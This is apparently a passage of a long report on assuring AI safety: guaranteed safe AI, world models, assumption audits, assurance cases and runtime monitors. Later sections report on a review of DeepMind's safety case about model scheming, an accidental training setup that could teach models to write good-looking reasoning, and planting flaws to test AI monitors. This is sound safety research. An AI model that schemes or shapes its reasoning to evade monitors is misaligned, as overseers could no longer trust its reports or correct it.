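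Developers could choose a broader target, such as any answer that an AI judge flags as harmful. This would cover many outputs that nobody had listed, but it would miss any harm the judge didn't detect. A judge set up to detect dangerous instructions might not flag a helpful program with a hidden security hole.

Reading ordinary samples has an advantage here, because someone who reads 1,000 answers can notice a kind of behaviour that no one had thought to look for, add it to the list, and forecast how often it will occur. But if the behaviour appears in only 1 answer in a million, the reader has about a 99.9% chance of not seeing it, and nobody will know to forecast it.

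## Guaranteed safe AI and world models for open-ended settings

Someone has to name a rare output before forecasting it. Another approach is to describe the effects that an AI system must not have on the world, and prove that none of its actions will have them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among its 17 authors.

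They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They cite bridges as a more hopeful example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade, an improvement they credit to better civil engineering theory.

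### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model describes what could happen after each action the AI system might take. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system's actions against the specification and produces a certificate that others can check.

Suppose an AI system schedules power stations. The world model would describe how the grid responds to a schedule, the specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, and the verifier would reject any schedule it could not prove meets the specification. The verifier can check each schedule without examining the system that wrote it, so that system could be a neural network nobody understands.

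The certificate can be a proof that the specification always holds, a proven upper limit on the chance of violating it, or an estimate that gets closer to a correct limit the longer the computer runs. The estimate is the weakest of the three, because at any moment the calculation may have missed an important way for things to go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

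| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data and the program. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested on whether it takes models written by scientists seriously enough |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the basic laws of physics |
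| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The video models that researchers use to test robots are at Level 1. Level 5 suits claims about the system itself, such as the claim that a controller never sends a command above a fixed limit. A similar scale for specifications ends with a formal statement of everything people might want in any context.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a search for good actions can favour those whose outcomes a learned model predicts too optimistically, much as robot policies can exploit errors in a simulator.

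The definition of guaranteed safe AI also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. This means there must be no relevant unknown unknowns, which no proof can establish.

### How the UK's programme has changed

Since mid-2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme to put these ideas into practice. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. The original plan was to build tools for modelling and proof, train specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the result in physical settings.

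ARIA has dropped much of the second and third parts. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why he had cancelled the main competition for machine-learning teams. He expected ordinary AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and thought he would probably have selected no team. ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. ARIA also invited further proposals, with a first deadline of 31 October 2026.

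Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from training AI models to building tools. She also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to release powerful AI only behind a verifying gatekeeper, which was one of the programme's original aims.

By late 2026 ARIA was still building and testing the toolkit. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Energy grids and clinical trials are still possible applications, but the programme now focuses mainly on software, whose environment is much easier to describe formally. ARIA says it changed focus because of the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that modelling physical systems had failed. Dalrymple has nevertheless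 lowered expectations. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (January 2026) reported his view that a full guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time.

In the thesis, Ammann also accepts that as proofs grow, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, which amounts to a computer-assisted audit of the assumptions.

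### A problem moved to the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing programs on random inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of the three-part proposal that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers still have to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each would or would not be a problem.

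Threat modelling also depends on what people can imagine, so it doesn't escape unknown unknowns. Hatfield-Dodds argues that if a guarantee is only as good as the list of dangers it is based on, experts may do more good by improving the list than by formalising it.

Hatfield-Dodds's best example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Such a proof would have to cover everything the sequence could do in a human body. Biologists are still finding molecules in the human gut whose function they don't know, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine could much more easily prove that an order matches nothing on a list of known dangerous sequences, but the list would omit any danger that biologists have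 not yet recognised.

Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that biology and society have no set of rules complete enough to support such proofs. Even with complete rules, a verifier would need detailed data about the current state of the relevant part of the world. His example is NASA's Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. The guarantee for its software covered certain programming errors, but not the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer.

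Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They note that even a perfect model of physical laws would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

### Known physics, cautious models and safe modes

Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary experience, and that the remaining gaps concern extreme conditions, such as those near black holes, which don't matter for AI systems on Earth. He adds that engineers don't need to verify every possible machine, because they can design machines to be easy to verify.

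Knowing the laws of physics doesn't let us answer every question with them. For example, nobody can calculate a drug's side effects from the equations for electrons. But setting a safety bound is often much easier than making a prediction. By conservation of energy, a motor limited to 50 watts cannot deliver more than 5 joules in a tenth of a second, whatever its software commands. This limits how hard the motor can push, although the robot might still cause harm by dropping something heavy.

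Omohundro (2024) invited questions from sceptics in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*. Jobst Heitzig responded with the familiar objection that proofs apply only to a formal model. He also doubted that probabilities are a good way to model human behaviour or one-off disasters, and preferred models that consider the worst case.

Ammann makes a similar case for cautious models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model doesn't have to be exact if it is broad enough to include whatever actually happens. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that prediction is correct and any temperature below 50 is acceptable, the missing detail does no harm, and the verifier doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

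Checking a specification against every possible value works well for a temperature with a known limit, but less well for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. If the set is too small, it may omit what someone actually does. If it contains everything a person could do after reading a message, some of those actions will be harmful, and the verifier must reject every message. The difficulty is finding a set between those extremes and showing that it is large enough.

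Ammann's other defence is a monitor that switches the system to a cautious backup, like the one for the safe-distance rule, when observations don't match the model. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next few steps, the system will stay in a state from which this backup can recover.

Switching to a backup works only if the monitor detects the problem while the backup can still help, as with a car that stops in unfamiliar conditions. An AI adviser's bad advice may take months to cause harm, and by then people will have acted on it.

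Limiting the guarantee to a short period also helps. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, a proven specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ if the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the bound is 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Somebody also has to justify that ε, which by the 3/n rule would take about 30,000 steps without an error, under conditions like those in use.

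Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans well enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But dangerous planning ability doesn't imply a model good enough to prove safety, because a plan can succeed if the planner understands one route to its goal, while a guarantee has to cover every route to harm. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent often succeeds with a completely wrong model of the parts of its environment that don't affect its goal.

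### What could take the place of physics

Physical laws are useful in a weather model because they relate measurable quantities in the same way under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Comparable guarantees for a policy that writes messages, trades shares or tries to change people's minds require another source of reliable constraints.

One candidate is a limit on the rate of change, like the one in the robustness checker that Murray tested. If a policy's safety score is 0.5 above the danger level at some input and can change by at most 5 per unit of distance from it, the policy is safe out to a distance of 0.5/5 = 0.1. To use this limit, engineers need a measure of distance under which nearby inputs should be treated similarly.

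No such measure exists for text. "Delete the files" and "Do not delete the files" differ by only two words but call for opposite actions, so a policy whose response changed only slightly with each word would get one of them wrong. Engineers can instead measure the distance between the numbers that a neural network assigns to two sentences, but the guarantee then depends on that network. Market prices have units, but they can jump after unexpected news. Surveys can measure how far persuasion moves opinions on average, but nobody knows a limit on how far one message can move one person.

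A *barrier function* gives each state of a system a number that is zero or more only if the state is safe. If the number starts at zero or more and no permitted action can take it below zero, the system stays safe at every later step. In the safe-distance rule for cars, the number is the actual gap minus the required one.

Suppose a trading program starts with £1,000 and must never owe money, so its cash can serve as the barrier function. If it may only buy shares with cash it already has, it cannot fall into debt, whatever the market does. If it may also borrow 10 shares, sell them for £50 each and return them later, it will have £1,500 after the sale. But if the price then rises to £200, buying the shares back will cost £2,000. Share prices have no upper limit, so guaranteeing that the program stays out of debt now requires an assumption about how far they can rise.

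The barrier also protects only this account, and would not stop the program from buying so heavily that it disrupted the market for everyone else. Ammann hopes that AI will discover barrier functions that are too complicated for people to write by hand, and that a small trusted program will check them. Even so, someone must be able to measure the state and limit how much one action can change it. For persuasion, the state would have to include a person's beliefs, which nobody can measure reliably during a conversation.

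Symmetries, which are changes that should make no difference, can extend a result from one case to many. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle game in which every button only rearranges coloured tiles, so the number of tiles of each colour can never change. If a level requires a yellow tile and there isn't one, no sequence of button presses can win.

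Money has some exact symmetry and conservation rules. Converting every amount from pounds to pence should not change a decision, and a payment that leaves one account must arrive in another. In language, a safe policy should treat two requests with the same meaning alike, but there is no formal test for sameness of meaning. Developers can at least swap names or political parties in a prompt and compare the answers. A symmetric policy may still be harmful, because it could manipulate supporters of both parties equally well.

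Limits on access avoid the need to define harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm can be complete. If O is what people really count as harmful and I is the specification, the information that I carries about O is always less than the total uncertainty in O:

I(O; I) < H(O).

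A standard theorem gives only "less than or equal to", and the strict inequality also depends on Young's premise that harm lies outside anything the system can specify. An incomplete definition can still be safe if it forbids more than it needs to, just as a cautious world model can be safe without being exact. Young's practical proposal is to limit a machine's speed, force and reach in hardware, as a circuit breaker limits current, whatever commands the software sends.

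Cryptography can do something similar for software. If approving a payment requires a secret 128-bit key, a program that tried a trillion random keys per second for a century would have about one chance in 10¹⁷ of finding it. This assumes the key was chosen at random and has not leaked, and there is no other way to approve the payment. Engineers can check who holds a key, cap the size of a trade and count the people who receive a message. But these measures don't limit how the message affects its readers, so an AI system without the key might persuade someone who has it to approve the payment.

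### Learned rules with machine-checked consequences

Where nobody knows the rules, an AI system could try to learn them and then prove what follows. Pan and colleagues tested this on games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that reveals neither the rules nor the goal. Their system works in four steps:

1. An AI model plays the game and writes its guesses about the rules as short programs.
2. The system tests every guess on all the moves recorded so far. It allows no further move until the AI model has revised or withdrawn any guess that the record contradicts.
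3. It combines the remaining guesses into a smaller set of rules and translates them into Lean.
4. It proves in Lean what those rules make possible or impossible.

For the main experiment, the researchers altered two levels of a game in which moves use up points. An exhaustive search of the game's own program showed that winning took at least 19 points on one level and 36 on the other. They set the budgets at 18 and 35, so neither level could be won. The system ran three times on each level and produced a valid proof of impossibility every time. Two leading AI models with ordinary programming tools produced no such proof in twelve runs.

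However, only four of the six proofs gave the correct minimum cost. One gave 20 instead of 19, and another gave 47 instead of 37 (counting the final move, as that run did). In both cases the learned rules were too restrictive. In the first, the system had not learned that the player's block could collect fuel by growing onto it. In the second, it attributed a failed shot to limited range when the terrain was the cause.

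If winning stood for causing harm, the second proof would have ruled out harm at costs where it was possible, even though every step of the reasoning was valid and a trusted kernel had checked it. A rule that allows too little can hide a danger in this way, whereas one that allows too much would only have made the system too cautious. Pan and colleagues therefore require a learned model to reproduce every lowest-cost winning sequence in the real game before they apply a proof of impossibility to that game. Through further exhaustive checks, they found that they could extend five of the six proofs to the real games.

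In the two faulty runs, the system found both mistakes within four more attempts and proved the correct bounds after being told only that a cheaper win existed. But this hint came from researchers who could search the whole game, and nobody can search every possible future of a market to check whether a proof has missed something.

The proofs also helped locate errors. In a separate test on one level, the researchers put a false rule into a correct model and asked Claude to find a move that exposed it. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when it had the faulty model and its proof, and in 29 when it also had a list of the rules the proof used. Telling Claude which rule was false raised the total only to 30. An auditor who knows which assumptions a proof relies on can therefore search for a mistake much more efficiently, if the mistake is in one of them.

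Learned rules can support the kind of monitoring Ammann recommends. When the researchers changed a game so that each click altered 110 or 146 cells instead of 38, the rules flagged all 4,031 recorded moves as inconsistent, though the change was large and immediately visible. In a different game, the rules wrongly rejected up to about 1 in 190 valid moves on unfamiliar screens, which would mean many false alarms for a system making thousands of moves a day.

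These games are deterministic, and every move has an immediate, visible result. A conversation or a market rarely returns to exactly the same state, so an AI system usually cannot repeat a move to check a rule. It could learn statistical regularities instead, but people may change their behaviour once they notice that a system relies on it.

### Certifying only the parts that matter

Lu and colleagues accept that no agent will understand its whole environment, and they prove a version of this. If an agent of a certain simple kind is imperfect, then for any margin you choose, some sufficiently long goal will make it fall short of the best possible performance by that margin. Small weaknesses add up when a goal requires the same step many times. Lu and colleagues therefore certify individual transitions, such as the chance that turning a key opens a door.

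Their method infers what the agent believes from its choices. Suppose the door opens 30% of the time. The agent may choose between two goals, that the door opens exactly r times in n attempts or exactly r + 1 times. The larger number is the better choice as long as the true probability is above

(r + 1)/(n + 1).

With n = 100, an ideal agent prefers 30 openings to 29 because 30/101 is just below 0.3, and prefers 30 to 31 because 31/101 is just above 0.3. It therefore switches at r = 30, and the method estimates the agent's belief as 30.5/101, or about 0.302.

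Real agents make mistakes. Let δ be the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible on these test goals. For a certified transition with true probability p, the error in the estimate is at most

1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

For n = 100 and p = 0.5, this is about 0.8 percentage points if δ is 0.01, and 3.7 if δ is 0.1.

In a simulated maze with 625 positions, the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently found nearly the shortest route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often went in circles.

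To decide whether a transition passes, the method needs the true probability, or a very good estimate of it, from an outside reference. Engineers can measure how often a door opens, but they have no comparable figure for how often a new argument will persuade a particular person to hand over a password. The certificate also provides no guarantee about transitions outside the certified set. A developer could confine an agent to certified transitions only in an environment where the developer controls what can happen next.

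### A bound on harm when the right model is unknown

The Bayesian approach keeps many possible world models instead of choosing one. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues derived a limit on the probability of harm under the true model, even though nobody knows which one that is. Each hypothesis h about the world gives some probability, harm(h), that a proposed action will cause harm. The argument has three steps:

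1. Let w be the probability given to the true hypothesis before seeing any data. Let R be the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, divided by their probability under the true one. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected value of R is never more than 1. By a standard inequality, the chance that R ever exceeds 1/δ is then at most δ, where δ is the chance of error we are willing to accept.
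2. After the data, the probability of the true hypothesis is w/R. With probability at least 1 − δ, it therefore never falls below δw.
3. The true probability of harm is then at most

max over h of [P(h | data) × harm(h)] / (δw).

Suppose w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so δw = 0.0005. If the largest product of a hypothesis's probability and its predicted harm is one in a million, the true probability of harm is at most 0.002. A verifier could refuse any action for which this limit is too high.

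The result depends heavily on w. If w were one in a million, the same calculation would give a limit of 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If w is zero, there is no limit, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. The same is true of a danger that appears in none of the hypotheses, however much data the system collects. Developers also can't look up w, because they don't know which hypothesis is true.

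They could include many more hypotheses, for example by giving some weight to every possible computer program and less to longer ones. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact calculations of this kind are usually impractical, and suggest training neural networks to approximate them. The approximation might then miss the hypothesis that predicts harm.

A broader set also makes the verifier more cautious. Some hypotheses will match the true one on everything observed so far and predict disaster only if the system does something new. Past data cannot reduce their probability relative to the true hypothesis. If the developers give these hypotheses much weight, the verifier will reject almost every new action, but leaving them out risks excluding one that is right.

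## Which assumptions failed, and whether anyone had written them down

A missing hypothesis is only one of the false assumptions that can undermine a safety claim. The table gives one important assumption for each kind of evidence, from verified servers to world models.

| Case | Claim | Assumption that failed or could fail | Written down? | Testable? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
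| Verified servers | Copies of the data stay causally consistent | The network layer never delivers an old packet again | Yes, in the formal model | Yes | A test that repeated packets |
| Proof checkers | An accepted proof is valid | The kernel checks every part of a definition | Yes, as part of the trusted computing base | Yes, but not completely | A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture |
| Neural networks | No image in the ε-ball changes the answer | The computer does not round its results | By some researchers | Yes | Images adjusted to the limit of the proof |
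| Safe-distance rule | A car that keeps its distance cannot hit the one in front | b_min is less than b_max | Only in the middle of the proof | Yes | Equations for how both cars move |
| Road mileage | A clean record limits the future failure rate | Cars do not fail together | Yes, in the statistics | Only when rare events occur | A blackout in San Francisco |
| Robot simulators | A policy that works in simulation works on the robot | Commands and sensor readings arrive without delay | No | Yes | Real robots that oscillated |
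| Extreme heat | The hottest day cannot exceed about 35.5 °C | Apart from gradual warming, the distribution stays the same | Yes | Not from a short record | The 2021 heatwave |
| Weather forecasts | An ensemble shows how likely a record is | The forecasts are spread widely enough | Yes | Yes, against past weather | Records hotter than all 50 forecasts |
| Rare outputs | A fitted line predicts the worst output in wide use | The highest scores stay on the line | Yes | Only as far as the data go | Real prompts, for which the forecasts were too low |
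| Guaranteed safe AI | No permitted action leads to a forbidden outcome | The world model covers every relevant effect | Yes, in the definition | Not completely | In a game, a search of all possible moves |

In nearly every row of the table, somebody had written the assumption down, if only inside a proof or a formula. The table probably overstates how often this happens, because it can't include assumptions that no one has noticed. Even when an assumption was written down, there was no guarantee that anyone checked it.

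### Four kinds of assumption

Assumptions differ in what engineers can do about them:

- *Stated and tested*, like the spread of a weather ensemble, which forecasters compare with the weather that follows.
- *Stated but untested*, like the network conditions in Chapar's formal model before anyone repeated a packet.
- *Unstated but expressible*, like the braking condition missing from the safe-distance rule, which needs only symbols already in the formula.
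- *Not expressible*, like delay in a simulator whose equations have no term for it.

Testing cannot guarantee that an assumption holds, since Lean's kernel had a serious bug despite years of use and several other checkers. Still, many stated assumptions have never been tested, even when a test would take little effort. Engineers can repeat packets or run a neural network on the actual chip, and Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests the interfaces of verified servers in this way. But nobody can check the tail of a distribution beyond the available data.

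An assumption that could be written down can stay hidden because it is built into the notation. Jaeger and Hardin note that in the B method, every abstract set a developer declares is finite and has at least one member. A developer who forgets this can write a contradictory specification without any warning. They also describe a well-known specification for a database of people in which each new person must have a father and a mother already in the database. The database starts empty, so nobody can ever be added. Some tools catch such mistakes by requiring a proof that a rule's conditions can be met at least once.

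An assumption conceals an unknown unknown for a model only if the model cannot express that assumption. People may still know about the danger, as control engineers knew about delay. Rueß and Burton add that such gaps can also appear after the design is finished, when conditions change.

*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. In 2013 researchers proved, in about 200,000 lines, that seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another. The Spectre attack appeared some years later. It exploits the way processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need and running them early. Running them early causes small differences in timing that an attacker can use to work out a secret.

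The proof's model did not represent time, so it could not represent the leak. Böhme treats this as an unknown unknown. That is fair for the way speculative execution caused the leak, but seL4's developers had already said that their proof did not cover timing leaks.

A single method can depend on several kinds of assumption. The safe-distance rule depends on its overlooked condition and on stated braking limits, which engineers can test. It also has no variable for a mudslide.

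Before engineers can test a catch-all assumption, such as "the world model covers every relevant effect" or "conditions stay the same", they have to break it into specific statements.

### Assurance cases and defeaters

An *assumption audit* is a systematic attempt to identify the assumptions behind a whole safety claim. Engineers often organise it around an *assurance case*, usually called a safety case when the claim concerns safety. This is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with a main claim at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and evidence such as test results supporting those.

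In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step of an argument to be deductive where possible, so that the narrower claims together imply the broader one. Suppose engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with hazards A, B and C. The step is deductive only if they add the claim that there are no other hazards, which they must then support.

A *defeater* is a reason why the argument might fail. It can undercut a claim, by showing that the evidence does not justify it, or rebut the claim with evidence that it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the search for defeaters with a claim based on random testing. Suppose the makers of a reactor's shutdown system report that it passed 3,000 tests, and conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. A reviewer could ask:

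1. Did it pass 3,000 tests in a row? If failures along the way did not count, almost any system would get there eventually.
2. Would anyone have recognised a failure? The *test oracle*, which judges the results, may be wrong.
3. Was the tested software the version now in use?
4. Did the tests resemble real demands?

Each doubt, or defeater, stays open in the case until the team refutes it or explicitly accepts it as a remaining doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies this method to AI, a single unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the main one.

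Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. If e is the evidence and c the claim, one measure of this is

[P(e|c) − P(e|not c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|not c)].

Suppose the evidence for the test oracle is that it worked well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed. An oracle that mishandles the new requirements would have done equally well on the old version, so the measure is zero. If a new check had a 90% chance of success with a sound oracle and a 10% chance with an unsound one, the measure would be 0.8. They recommend asking the question informally in most cases, without numbers.

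Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a finished case is *indefeasibility*, meaning that reviewers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They say a case falls short if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. If this is taken literally, no one could ever show that a case meets the standard. When they are unsure that a list of doubts is complete, they add an entry called "other doubts" with no supporting evidence. This keeps the gap visible but does not tell anyone what to test.

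Small doubts also add up. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true and each is 99% certain, the chance that all are true is about 82%. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway tested 12 more elaborate methods of calculating confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the tests used altered versions of the proposers' own examples and showed that every method could give implausible results.

If a method averaged confidence across ten hazards, a case with 99% confidence on nine and none on the tenth would score 89%, even though nothing showed that the tenth was under control. Graydon and Holloway's result is a good reason to distrust a single confidence score, but not a reason to avoid listing the doubts.

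### A monitor for a bouncing ball

Engineers write most of an assurance case before a system goes into use. A *runtime monitor* can then check some of the case's assumptions while the system operates. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains ModelPlex, which derives these monitors from a proof about a physical system. The proofs come from KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that engineers have used for ground robots and railways. Platzer points out that proving a model of a bouncing ball and then renaming its file "car" would not make any car safer.

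In his example, somebody drops a ball from a height H. The model says that the ball falls under gravity, g, and bounces without losing any speed. KeYmaera X proves that the ball never rises above H. Let x and v be the ball's height and velocity at one measurement, and x⁺ and v⁺ the values at the next. The monitor includes the condition

2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²,

which expresses conservation of energy.

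Suppose g is 10 m/s² and the ball falls from 5 m. It reaches the ground at 10 m/s, and in the model it leaves at the same speed. A real ball might leave at 8 m/s. If the monitor compares the moment of release with the moment just after the bounce, the left side is 20 × (0 − 5) = −100 and the right side is 0 − 8² = −64. The monitor fires because the two sides differ.

This alarm is harmless, because the slower ball rises to only 3.2 m. If a child hit the ball as it bounced and it left at 12 m/s, the right side would be −144. The monitor would fire again, but the ball would rise to 7.2 m, well above H. In both cases the monitor detects that the model is wrong, but does not show whether the error matters.

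A proof that allowed the ball to lose speed would be more useful. The equals sign in the condition would become ≤, so the monitor would accept the slower ball (−100 ≤ −64) and still reject the faster one.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check for safety cases. Reviewers would list the simplifications in an argument and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision. For example, the assumption that a ball loses no energy when it bounces is true enough for showing how high a dropped ball can rise, but useless for predicting when it will come to rest.

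For a machine with a controller, ModelPlex can also check commands. If a command breaks the proven rules, the monitor blocks it before it reaches the motors, and a safe fallback takes over. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends the method to imperfect sensors, explains that the system can recover because the wrong command has not yet had any physical effect. But when the monitor detects that the machine's motion has departed from the model, that motion has already happened, so the fallback may come too late.

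A monitor can respond to causes nobody imagined if they change something it measures. The proof has no variable for a child, but the monitor detects the extra speed. A ball that caught fire would still pass every check. A monitor that compared the contents of seL4's memory with the model would probably have missed Spectre too, because that attack reveals secrets through timing.

### What audits find and miss

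A Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they had left many of the hazards on their list unresolved. Their reliance on this record, a form of empirical evidence, weakened the audit that should have tested whether the aircraft was safe.

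*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites work by Jatho and colleagues, who used a hazard analysis that covers the people and organisations around a machine as well as the machine itself. They applied it to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers often overlook such hazards because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly.

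*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an audit that took six outside reviewers about four person-months. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both awareness of its own situation and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and that tests indicated it did not have both.

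The reviewers found that the safety case did not define severe harm or specify whether the "model" included its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant one laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind could have written down all three definitions without new research.

They also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind had used to argue that an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Two software failures caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders.

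CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, but they show that a single change can do great damage after passing ordinary checks.

Before the review's structured analysis, each reviewer read the case alone and noted any doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the later findings, and reviewers with more relevant experience had noticed more. The structured analysis failed to develop several significant points from the notes, including the possibility that a model is partly able to scheme. With only one team and one case, it is hard to say how much the structure added to the reviewers' expertise.

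METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the report's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR thought this objection would still apply after the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

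*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of some models' written reasoning to the system that rewarded them during training. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. The error affected several models and went unnoticed for a long time. Anyone who treats written reasoning as evidence of safety assumes that training did not distort it. Reviewing a document that relies on this assumption may not reveal such a mistake, because checking the assumption requires access to the training process.

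None of these audits measured what share of the flaws the reviewers missed. One way to measure this is to plant flaws deliberately. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes doing so to test the oversight of AI agents inside AI companies, by counting the planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. According to the paper, nobody has run or published such a test of the human reviewers.

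The same idea could work for safety cases. Suppose an organiser plants 50 flaws, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 20 genuine ones. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 25 genuine flaws, and about five remain. However, somebody has to think of a flaw before planting it, so the test cannot measure how well reviewers find problems that nobody has imagined.

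*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) reports a simpler version, with a language model as the reviewer. The model found nearly all the structural defects that researchers had planted in small diagrams of arguments, such as claims that supported each other in a circle. It also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams. The planted defects were visible in the diagrams, whereas a missing assumption may leave no trace.

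Language models can also suggest defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) includes one about a CERN safety argument's complete reliance on one system to detect beam loss. Human reviewers scored whether such suggestions were specific and reasonable, but those scores do not measure how many real problems the model missed.

### Is a written list worth having?

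A written list of assumptions shows engineers what to test and gives critics specific claims to challenge. The reviewers could challenge DeepMind's premise about human oversight because DeepMind had published it. In Pan and colleagues' experiment with a planted false rule, Claude exposed the mistake much more often when it had a list of the rules the proof used.

But a list can also make people less careful. Libcrux's public status table listed proofs as complete when the build system had skipped them, and the Nimrod was unsafe despite having a safety case. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-generated safety cases will make this worse, because a document can seem coherent even if nobody involved understands the system.

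No procedure can prove that a list of assumptions is complete, because the claim that people have looked everywhere is another assumption. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collects doubts from published cases, which could remind reviewers of problems that others have found. Such a collection is weakest on dangers that have not yet appeared in any case.

Böhme proposes treating every guarantee as provisional. Researchers should keep trying to break the system despite its guarantee. When they succeed, they should repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, then start again. This approach is reasonable for software and resembles what Lean's developers did in 2026. It is much less suitable where the first counterexample might be a disaster.

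Developers can measure how often their list misses a cause by checking, after each accident or near miss, whether its cause was already listed. If 29 independent incidents all had listed causes, they could say with 95% confidence that unlisted causes account for fewer than one incident in ten. These checks would also help them choose θ, the prior probability that a failure is impossible. But the causes of common incidents may be a poor guide to those of rare disasters.

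### Auditing an estimate from trials

People can also list and test the assumptions behind an estimate based on observed failures. The reviewer's four questions about the shutdown system apply to any such estimate, and people need to break down the assumption that "conditions stay the same", just as they do for a model.

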